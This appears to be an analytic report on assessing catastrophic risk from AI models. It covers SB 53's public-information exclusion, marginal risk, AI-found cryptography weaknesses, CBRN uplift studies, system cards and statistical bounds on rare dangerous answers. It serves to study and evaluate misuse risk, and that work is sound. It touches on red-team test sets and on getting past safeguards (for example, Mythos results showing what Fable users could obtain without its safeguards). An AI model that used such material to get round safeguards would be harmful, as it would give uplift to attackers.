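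Bostrom's definition covers only true information, whereas clause 5.3 also covers falsehoods and manipulation. The harms from falsehoods and manipulation accumulate over many answers, so the assessor should measure the combined rate of such outputs across all users and compare it with the threshold for society.

### The public-information exclusion in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", unless the public source is itself a foundation model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and all the well-known chatbots count.) The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the exclusion among the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. The analysis paraphrases it as covering information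 in "substantially the same form" as a public source, which would be a narrower exclusion. The act's definitions explain neither phrase.

The exclusion clearly applies when a model recites a textbook paragraph, and clearly doesn't when no public source exists. Most of the outputs that worry assessors fall between these cases. Suppose a model combines facts from ten papers into one ordered procedure. The act refers to "a source", which could mean that a single source must contain the whole procedure. But under California's usual rules for interpreting its codes, the singular includes the plural, so a developer could argue that the ten papers together are enough. The word "form" gives a better reason for counting the procedure, because ten papers that use three specialist vocabularies and don't indicate the order of the steps are hardly similar in form to a numbered list.

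Troubleshooting is even harder to classify. A person describes what they did and what went wrong, and the model works out the likely mistake. The principle behind the diagnosis may be in any textbook, but no public source discusses this person's mistake. Read literally, the exclusion never applies to troubleshooting, but it nearly always applies if a public principle is enough. Advice fitted to one user's equipment, budget or skill raises the same difficulty.

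The literal reading seems better. The act covers "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons, and most of what any expert knows is published somewhere. If drawing on public principles were enough to exclude assistance, the category would cover little. The literal reading also covers trivial advice, but the act's other conditions can exclude it.

"Publicly accessible" is also vague about how much effort access may take. A thesis that exists only on paper in one university library is publicly accessible in that anyone may travel there and ask for it. An assessor can make the phrase usable by setting a limit, such as two days of searching by a person with a given education.

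Even where the exclusion does not apply, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. A model clearly does so if it supplies the one step an attacker could not work out, and clearly does not if it only translates the attacker's train timetable. The act gives no guidance on cases in between. California's civil courts use a "substantial factor" test for causation, which requires more than a remote or trivial contribution, and a judge might well borrow it. That test would still not settle the case of advice that saved an attacker two weeks in a year-long project. The advice was decisive if the attacker was about to give up, but it hardly mattered if a colleague would have given the same answer the next morning. Nobody can know in advance how much advice will matter to one person, so an assessor has to estimate its effect on a group, which is what uplift studies do.

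| Output | Excluded as public information? | Material contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook passage, recited | Yes | Irrelevant once excluded |
| Specialist paper, put into plain language | Unclear; the facts are the same but the form is not | Yes, if the reader could not have followed the original |
| Procedure assembled from ten papers | Probably not | Yes, if finding and ordering the steps was the obstacle |
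| Diagnosis of one user's failed attempt | No on a literal reading, yes on a loose one | Yes, if the user would otherwise have stayed stuck |
| Result that no one has published | No | Only if someone can act on it |

The two tests can also conflict. If a model recites a public manual and a reader uses it to kill 60 people, the model may have contributed materially, but the act excludes the risk. A developer can rely on that exclusion for legal compliance. An assessor following clause 5.3 has no such exclusion, and would do better to presume that public information is out of scope and drop the presumption where a model makes the information much easier to find.

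### Whether only added risk should count

The argument for the exclusion is that an AI model should be judged only on the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), defined as the additional risk to society compared with existing technology, such as web search, or another stated reference point. They were writing about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the reasoning applies to any model.

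Their framework has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk without the model, describes the existing defences, gives the evidence that the model adds risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They explain how incomplete analysis leads researchers to talk past one another. For example, one correctly observes that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another correctly observes that the same information is on the internet.

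Good practical reasons support this approach. Refusing to repeat information from Wikipedia inconveniences students but does not slow an attacker who can read it online. Counting existing dangers against a model also diverts effort from the outputs where a safeguard could make a difference.

Assembling public facts and guiding people in using them still adds risk, even when every fact is public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* includes an example that supports this. People could fake sexual images with Photoshop long before generative AI, but Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk from open models, partly because non-experts can use them much more easily. The models made a skilled job easy without revealing anything secret. The same reasoning should apply to a model that coaches a beginner through laboratory work. The paper also cites a view that access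 to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack. If so, a model that recites facts adds little risk, but one that supplies some of the missing skill lowers a more important barrier.

Marginal risk is therefore a useful measure despite the objection, provided that the assessor compares what people can do and not just which facts they can reach. Each estimate of marginal risk should also include its date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have improved so much since then that nobody should reuse that judgement without new evidence.

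The choice of baseline causes more trouble, because it can hide how much the risk has grown over several releases. Suppose each new model raises a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous task by 2 percentage points over the previous model (an invented figure). If every developer uses the best existing model as the baseline, each can truthfully report an increase of only 2 points, even though the chance has risen by 20 points after ten releases.

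SB 53 avoids this by requiring the public source to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot exclude an answer just because a rival's chatbot also gives it. But if a user posts the rival's answer on a blog, the blog is arguably such a source, and the developer could then exclude the answer. Ordinary web searches now also return AI-written pages and summaries, so a baseline of "internet access" includes some AI help unless the assessor removes it.

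Assessors should set the scope using a fixed baseline of sources that involve no AI, with the date stated. Developers can fairly object that if anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding the same answer from a new one may protect nobody. That is a reason to choose different safeguards, but it doesn't make the information less dangerous. Assessors can compare the model with other available ones later, when they decide what a safeguard would achieve.

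Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody yet understands. This gap matters most for new information, because a baseline cannot include a danger that no one has thought of.

### New knowledge and the cryptography findings of 2026

New information automatically passes both tests, since no public source contains it and no existing tool supplies it, but that does not make it dangerous. Some of the best cases in 2026 came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure.

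Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targets a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use at the time.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model. They concern lattices, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. The main result is a method a quantum computer could use to solve certain lattice problems. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of this type, so the result looks like an obvious candidate for a catastrophic risk assessment.

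The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, examined the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the result breaks neither standard. Let n be the size of each structured component of the lattice and k the number of components. The method's running time is roughly n^(p(k) · log n), where p(k) is a polynomial in k. For fixed k, this grows with n far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k, which is in the exponent, so the attack gets no benefit from very large n. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this method would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

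The lattice attack is therefore new, true and public, but nobody can use it. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break, even when a computer has verified the proof. An assessor could reasonably leave the attack out for now, but not permanently, because CIRG expects others to improve it in the near future. New knowledge can also lower a risk. The other three papers, for example, increased Anthropic's confidence in a different family of lattices.

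The findings the companies kept back are more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries affect systems "currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

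These findings belong in an assessment because they concern systems that people rely on now, and if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too. They also show that the scope has to include what unreleased models produce inside a company, since no customer received these outputs. SB 53 might still miss them, because its category for expert help does not cover cyberattacks.

People disagree about whether such research should continue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) carried a report that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend it, though the companies' statement suggests they are still testing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure without slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues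 that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger and that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Her argument is persuasive for cryptography, because defenders can replace a weak system once they know about it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027. The argument applies poorly to biology, where a newly discovered weakness in human immunity could take years to remedy or might never be remedied. An assessor should therefore note, for each piece of new information, whether defenders could use it and how long they would need.

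Secrecy also has drawbacks. Rumours about the lattice papers spread for days before publication, and in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi defended the company and pointed out that critics who assumed nothing else was going on were wrong. But even a careful announcement is a mild idea hazard, because other researchers learn from it that a search is likely to succeed. Google and Mozilla then announced that they would move away from P-256, a common component of encrypted web connections, and outsiders may, rightly or wrongly, take that as a hint about where to look.

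In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses pose no threat to people and might one day treat infections, so they fall well below any severity threshold. But nobody could tell which designs would work until someone built and tested them. New mathematics may be usable almost as soon as a model produces it, because a proof-checking program can confirm a result in minutes. The need to test a new biological design in a laboratory gives an assessor more time and another place to apply controls.

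The designs came from specialised models trained on genetic sequences. SB 53 covers only models built for "generality of output", so it probably would not apply to these models, however dangerous a design was. Clause 5.3 of the 2024 outline has no such limit.

### A decision procedure

An assessor can apply the test in four steps.

1. Name the severity threshold and describe a plausible route from the output to an event above it. If there is none, leave the output out.
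2. Describe the person who might misuse the output, including their skill, money and time. If that person could find the same help in usable form from sources without AI, within a stated effort, leave it out. The exception is a model that picks the information out of a large field for someone who did not know what to look for.
3. Judge whether the help removes an obstacle that would otherwise stop the person or delay them seriously. If it does, or if nobody can tell, include the output.
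4. If the information is new, find out whether anyone could act on it with equipment that exists or soon will. If not, or if no one has tested it, put it on a watch list with a date for review.

As a practice example, we can treat growing a pumpkin heavier than 500 kg as a catastrophe. Expert growers have passed 1,200 kg, so it is possible. The person to worry about is a beginner with a garden and one free summer.

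The beginner asks how far apart to plant the seeds, and the model repeats the advice on the seed packet. This advice could lead to the catastrophe, since every giant pumpkin grows from a planted seed. But the beginner could get the same help in the same form from the packet, so the output is excluded at step 2.

In July the pumpkin stops growing at 80 kg. The beginner sends photographs and a watering diary, and the model identifies the mistake, changes the feeding schedule and explains which other fruits to cut off. Growers' forums contain all the principles, but they are spread over thousands of posts, none about this plant, and the beginner would not have known what to search for. The attempt would end without the advice, so the assessor includes the output at step 3. A prize-winning grower would have spotted the mistake unaided, so an assessor who had described only experts at step 2 would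 have left the advice out.

Finally, the model proposes crossing two varieties that no one has crossed before and predicts a 600 kg pumpkin. No public source contains the idea, and nobody knows whether it works. Making the cross takes one summer and growing the seeds takes another, so the beginner cannot use the cross in time. The proposal goes on the watch list, with a review due after the second harvest. If a trial plot produces a 550 kg pumpkin before then, the proposal moves into the assessment, and the assessor should look again at every other cross the model has suggested.

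## Measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker

Including a piece of information in the assessment does not show how much it would help an attacker. The most direct way to measure that is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as written attack plans, harmless laboratory procedures and exam questions. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of different substitutes.

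The first controlled studies found little evidence that language models help attackers. As Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both studies are now out of date. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are enough to detect only a very large effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, but its study had only 8 to 10 people in each group.

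### Who takes part and what they attempt

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, worked with the firm Nemesys Insights on the most complete public study design so far. Under their Threshold Exceedance framework, researchers must decide before collecting data who counts as a non-expert, which attacks the study covers, and how large a difference between groups counts as material.

Each participant's education must fall within set limits. These are meant to exclude people with no training, who could not act on a model's instructions, and experts, who could manage without them. For chemistry and biology, the minimum is one college-level course in the subject, and the maximum is an unfinished undergraduate major or minor. For the radiological domain, the minimum is a course that covers radiation. The nuclear domain has no minimum, and its maximum is two courses in nuclear science.

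The second half of that reasoning is weaker than the first. A biology graduate may know a great deal but still lack one skill that a particular attack requires. A model that supplied that skill could matter more than one that coached a beginner. A study of beginners therefore cannot show that a model is safe when graduates use it, although the ceiling does make the results easier to interpret.

In three of the four scenarios, participants planned how a lone attacker with $7,500 could cause at least 100 casualties. That target is much nearer to SB 53's threshold than to the one in OpenAI's framework, although in the radiological scenario a casualty is anyone exposed to dangerous radiation, even someone who might recover. The nuclear scenario had no casualty target. In it, a smuggler with $75,000 tried to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border.

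Each plan had to cover the whole attack, from getting materials to delivery and avoiding capture. This matters because a model may help greatly at one stage and not at all at another, and an attack can fail at any stage. However, the researchers chose the weapon and the target themselves, so the study could not show whether a model would steer a beginner towards a workable choice, which may be some of the most valuable help.

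### Three groups and two kinds of uplift

The crossover group planned for six hours on the first day with ordinary internet access, then spent four hours on a second day revising the same plans with the model. The other two groups worked only on the first day, the control group with the internet and the treatment group with the model.

The researchers used these groups to estimate two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's effect on making a plan from scratch, which they measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. Revisionist uplift is its effect on improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first drafts. The two were worth separating because the estimates were significant in opposite directions in at least one domain.

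The revisionist estimate is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. Most people can improve a draft with four more hours, and the model's estimated effect includes all of that improvement. A fourth group that revised with the internet alone would separate the two effects.

### Scoring without knowing who had the model

Gupta and colleagues recruited 67 experts to score the plans. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime read each plan, and another expert joined them if their scores differed by 3 points on an 11-point scale or by 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. The technical experts rated the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each stage. The terrorism and crime specialists estimated the chance that the attacker would succeed in practical matters and the chance that the police would intervene. All scored each stage as if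 the earlier ones had succeeded, so that one early mistake did not lower every later score.

No expert knew which plans came from people with access to the model. Staff also removed giveaways, such as remarks about what "the LLM told me". But it is difficult to hide the model's involvement completely. A different study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that people with AI gave answers about 38 words longer and used numbered steps more often. An experienced reader could learn to recognise these differences. A simple check is to ask the experts to guess which plans had AI help and see whether they do better than chance.

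### Fixing the material difference in advance

Researchers who choose what counts as a material difference after seeing the results can nearly always find a definition that gives the answer they want. Gupta and colleagues set two conditions beforehand. The difference must be statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce, and at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Generative uplift and revisionist uplift each require at least one score that meets both conditions.

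The significance test has to allow for the number of scores. A chemical or biological plan has 29: five scores for each of five stages, plus four overall estimates. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless model would produce one or two significant differences by chance. Gupta and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

This correction prevents false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. For example, we can assume that scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the correction covers all 29 scores. With 45 plans in the treatment group and 92 for comparison, a true one-point improvement on any given score would then reach significance only about one time in three. A finding of no material uplift in a domain therefore does not rule out some uplift, possibly even an amount that the framework would call material.

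The framework adds three tests. The first is whether experts rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The second is whether at least 70% of the assisted plans involved interactive technical instruction. The third compares the experts' estimates of success with the record of real plots.

### What Amazon found

Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, although the published group sizes add up to 531. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it by a false name. The bracketed figures in the table are thresholds that Gupta and colleagues derived from past plots.

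| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met the test for material uplift, where people who planned with the model from the start got significantly better technical scores. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not the science, and the improvement fell just short of the test. Biology and nuclear smuggling showed no material uplift.

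The radiological finding is less secure than it appears in the table. The rule requires uplift in both making and revising plans, but Gupta and colleagues describe only the first for this domain. Technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 28% for plans made from scratch with the model, but only 17% for the revised plans. Either revision also produced a material gain that the paper doesn't describe, or Amazon applied its rule loosely. Anyone relying on the result should ask for both uplift estimates.

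The historical thresholds also need careful interpretation because they differ widely between domains. Of 42 known radiological plots, 3 led to the use of a weapon, so the radiological threshold for delivery is 7%. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 did, so the chemical threshold is 55%. The radiological plans passed with 23%, which would have fallen short of the chemical or biological threshold. These estimates may indicate how good the plans were, but they do not measure uplift, because they cover only plans made with the model and no unassisted plans for comparison.

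The most informative result may be that the model often gave expert-level instruction in all four domains but produced a confirmed improvement over the internet in only one. An assessor who read the conversations and ignored the control group would have reported danger in all four. In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of help the study had identified, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

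### The Active Site laboratory trial

A plan that looks convincing on paper can fail at the first attempt. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

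The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The researchers blocked the other group from using AI, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. The trial therefore had the kind of baseline an assessor needs, without AI and with a known date.

All the materials were harmless, but the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its published genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

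Four people with AI completed all three, against five without it. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Outcome | Ratio of success, AI to internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| A typical task, from a pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

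None of these differences is statistically significant, but several other results favour AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task.

### How little nine completions rule out

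In the AI group, 4 of 77 beginners completed the work, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. A headline could fairly report that AI did not help these beginners complete the work, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI does not help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better, so the result is very weak evidence about the direction of any effect.

The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out either relative increase.

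The trial is more informative in percentage points. The difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 in favour of AI, which excludes the 21.6-point gain in the original plan. The right measure depends on the assessor's question. The trial is fairly reassuring about how many beginners could finish in eight weeks, since few did in either group. But it provides almost no evidence about how much AI multiplies that number, and a doubling would matter if many people tried.

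The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. At the completion rate Hong and colleagues observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

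The pooled estimate of 1.42 partly solves this problem by combining all five tasks, and the same analysis puts the probability that AI helps with a typical task at 85.5%. The estimate deserves some weight, but Hong and colleagues chose the pooling method after seeing how few people had finished. They also warn against treating their results as a worst case, because users and models will both improve.

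### Why the Scale AI study points the other way

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues, many of them at the data company Scale AI, published a study with a far more alarming result. Their 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on a computer, either with AI or with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI from task to task. The other 47 had a technical background, and each typically did one programming or design task, either with AI or without it.

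AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) but describe it as 4.16 times more accurate. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate is odds of 5 to 95. With a baseline of 5%, this odds ratio corresponds to a success rate about 3.6 times as high, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task, for which participants received the key scientific paper at the start. They scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had the paper didn't need to search for the method. If so, much of the help a model gives a beginner may come from finding the right source, which is the attention hazard described in the previous section.

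The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A participant in a written test can score full marks by copying the model's answer, but a participant in a laboratory has to carry out the answer by hand, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like. Completing the core tasks also required three successes, so a participant could fail because of one wrong DNA sequence, even after weeks of good work.

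The studies also differ in their number of observations. Scale AI's participants answered many questions, whereas the main result of the Active Site trial depends on nine people. The two intervals overlap slightly on a common scale, from about 2.4 to 2.6. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 greatly improved beginners' answers, but nobody yet knows how much they improved beginners' practical work. An assessor should therefore expect larger uplift at the stages of an attack that depend on information than at those that depend on practical skill.

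### What question tests can stand in for

Developers rely heavily on question-and-answer tests because they cost far less than running a laboratory for eight weeks. The best known for this purpose is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must select every true one and no others. With four statements, random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

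According to Zhang and colleagues, experts without AI scored 22% on this test. Novices scored 5% without AI, no better than guessing would score on the shortest lists, and 28% with it. Earlier research had found that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. The comparison shows that the model contains knowledge that used to require years of training. It does not show that a beginner with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues.

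Researchers can test a model's knowledge with written questions and repeat the test on every new model within hours. Such tests are most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that does no better than guessing is unlikely to be much help with the same problems in practice. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in precise technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask such questions or to recognise a wrong answer. Written tests also do not measure manual skill, the ability to obtain materials or persistence after repeated failures.

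Testing the model alone also corrects a weakness of studies with people, which can understate how much a model could help an attacker. In the Scale AI study, models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. An attacker who trusted the model might have done better than these novices, so the assessor should report the model's own score beside the score of the people who used it.

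### Reporting standards and the latest system cards

Most assessors will read the developer's system card, a document that reports tests of a new model, rather than run an uplift study themselves. They will have to decide how far to trust the card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, STREAM, that gives them a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

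A report that meets the standard explains which threat a test concerns and what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It includes the version of the model tested, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty in the scores and a description of the human baseline. It also includes any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

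STREAM has two limits. Its main criteria cover question tests on chemistry and biology, with only preliminary guidance on studies with people. It also grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a well-described poor test could get full marks. Even so, Gupta and colleagues note that no model report met all the criteria when McCaslin and colleagues applied them.

Anthropic's recent system cards use two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic includes the Virology Capabilities Test in its evaluation for CB-1.

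Anthropic released its latest Fable and Mythos models on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Test results for Mythos therefore indicate what a person could obtain from Fable by getting past its safeguards.

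Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which of its ideas were new or important.

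Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Their answers, like the graders' figure of 15 days, are opinions about something that did not happen, so they are not strong evidence of uplift. The Active Site trial gives a reason for caution about such opinions, because between its second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group of experts working without the model would provide much better evidence than the participants' or graders' opinions.

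thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is justified, and STREAM asks developers for exactly this information. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons this year, as its *Risk Report* (2026) records, so two cards that both report a model below CB-2 may not be making the same claim.

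### How a study can mislead

The table lists the commonest problems and the direction in which each pushes the estimate of uplift.

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants, or few who succeed | Could be far too high or too low | Report the interval, and measure partial progress as well as completion |
| An outdated model | Too low | State the model's date, and repeat cheaper tests on the current one |
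| Participants who use the model badly | Too low for a skilled attacker | Train them, and report what the model scores alone |
| Scores for plans instead of actions | Could be too high or too low | Add a laboratory trial with harmless materials |
| Safeguards active during the test | Too low for anyone who can get past them | Test a version without them |
| AI summaries in the control group's searches | Too low | Block them and check the records |
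| Extra working time with the model | Too high | Give the control group the same time |

If a study finds that an old model gave substantial help, a more capable one without safeguards probably gives at least as much, so the result is still useful as a minimum estimate. A null result goes out of date much sooner. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, so it provides little evidence about the models of December 2026.

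Poor use of a model is harder to correct, because researchers do not know how well a real attacker would use it. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. A determined attacker might have months to learn what works, but might also be less able than a student volunteer. Studies should therefore include both skilled and unskilled users if possible.

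Scoring plans instead of actions can overstate a model's danger, because a fluent plan may hide a step that no beginner could perform. It can also understate the danger, because real attackers can try a step, fail and ask the model what went wrong. A written plan leaves out this troubleshooting, which may be where the model helps most. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experts could only predict whether a plan would work.

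An assessor with a limited budget can start by giving the current model question tests, without safeguards, and stop if it does no better than guessing. If it does well, a blind planning study can show which stages of an attack it improves, and a laboratory trial can then concentrate on the stages that need practical skill. The estimate of likelihood should use both the baseline and the whole interval for the multiplier. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the baseline is a 6.6% completion rate without AI, and the multiplier is between 0.24 and 2.62. Recording only "no significant uplift" would in effect set the multiplier to 1, which the trial does not justify.

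## Estimating how often a model gives a rare dangerous answer

Besides measuring uplift, an assessor needs to know how often the model gives a dangerous answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so such answers are rare, and a test of ordinary size may not produce any. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million similar requests.

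### The rule of three

The figure of 0.1% comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If each request has the same chance p of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that n requests in a row produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out any p that would produce no dangerous answers in less than 5% of such tests. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

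Over N further requests, the expected number of dangerous answers is then at most 3N/n. To keep that number below one over a million requests, the developer needs about three million tests without a dangerous answer. Even then, a model right at the bound would have a 63% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in a million requests. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 58 million such tests.

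Public test sets are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests, without a failure 73% of the time. It would pass AdvBench, which has 520, 59% of the time. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For the largest set the paper reviews, which has 2,100 requests, the bound is 0.14%.

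Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen seem more common than it is. The same problem arises in AI tests, where 30 answers with no failures give an upper bound of 10% however safe the model is. Reports should never present this bound as an estimate of the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exact version of the calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also works when a test finds some failures. When a test finds none, the lower end of the interval is zero, so the result is consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails at the upper bound.

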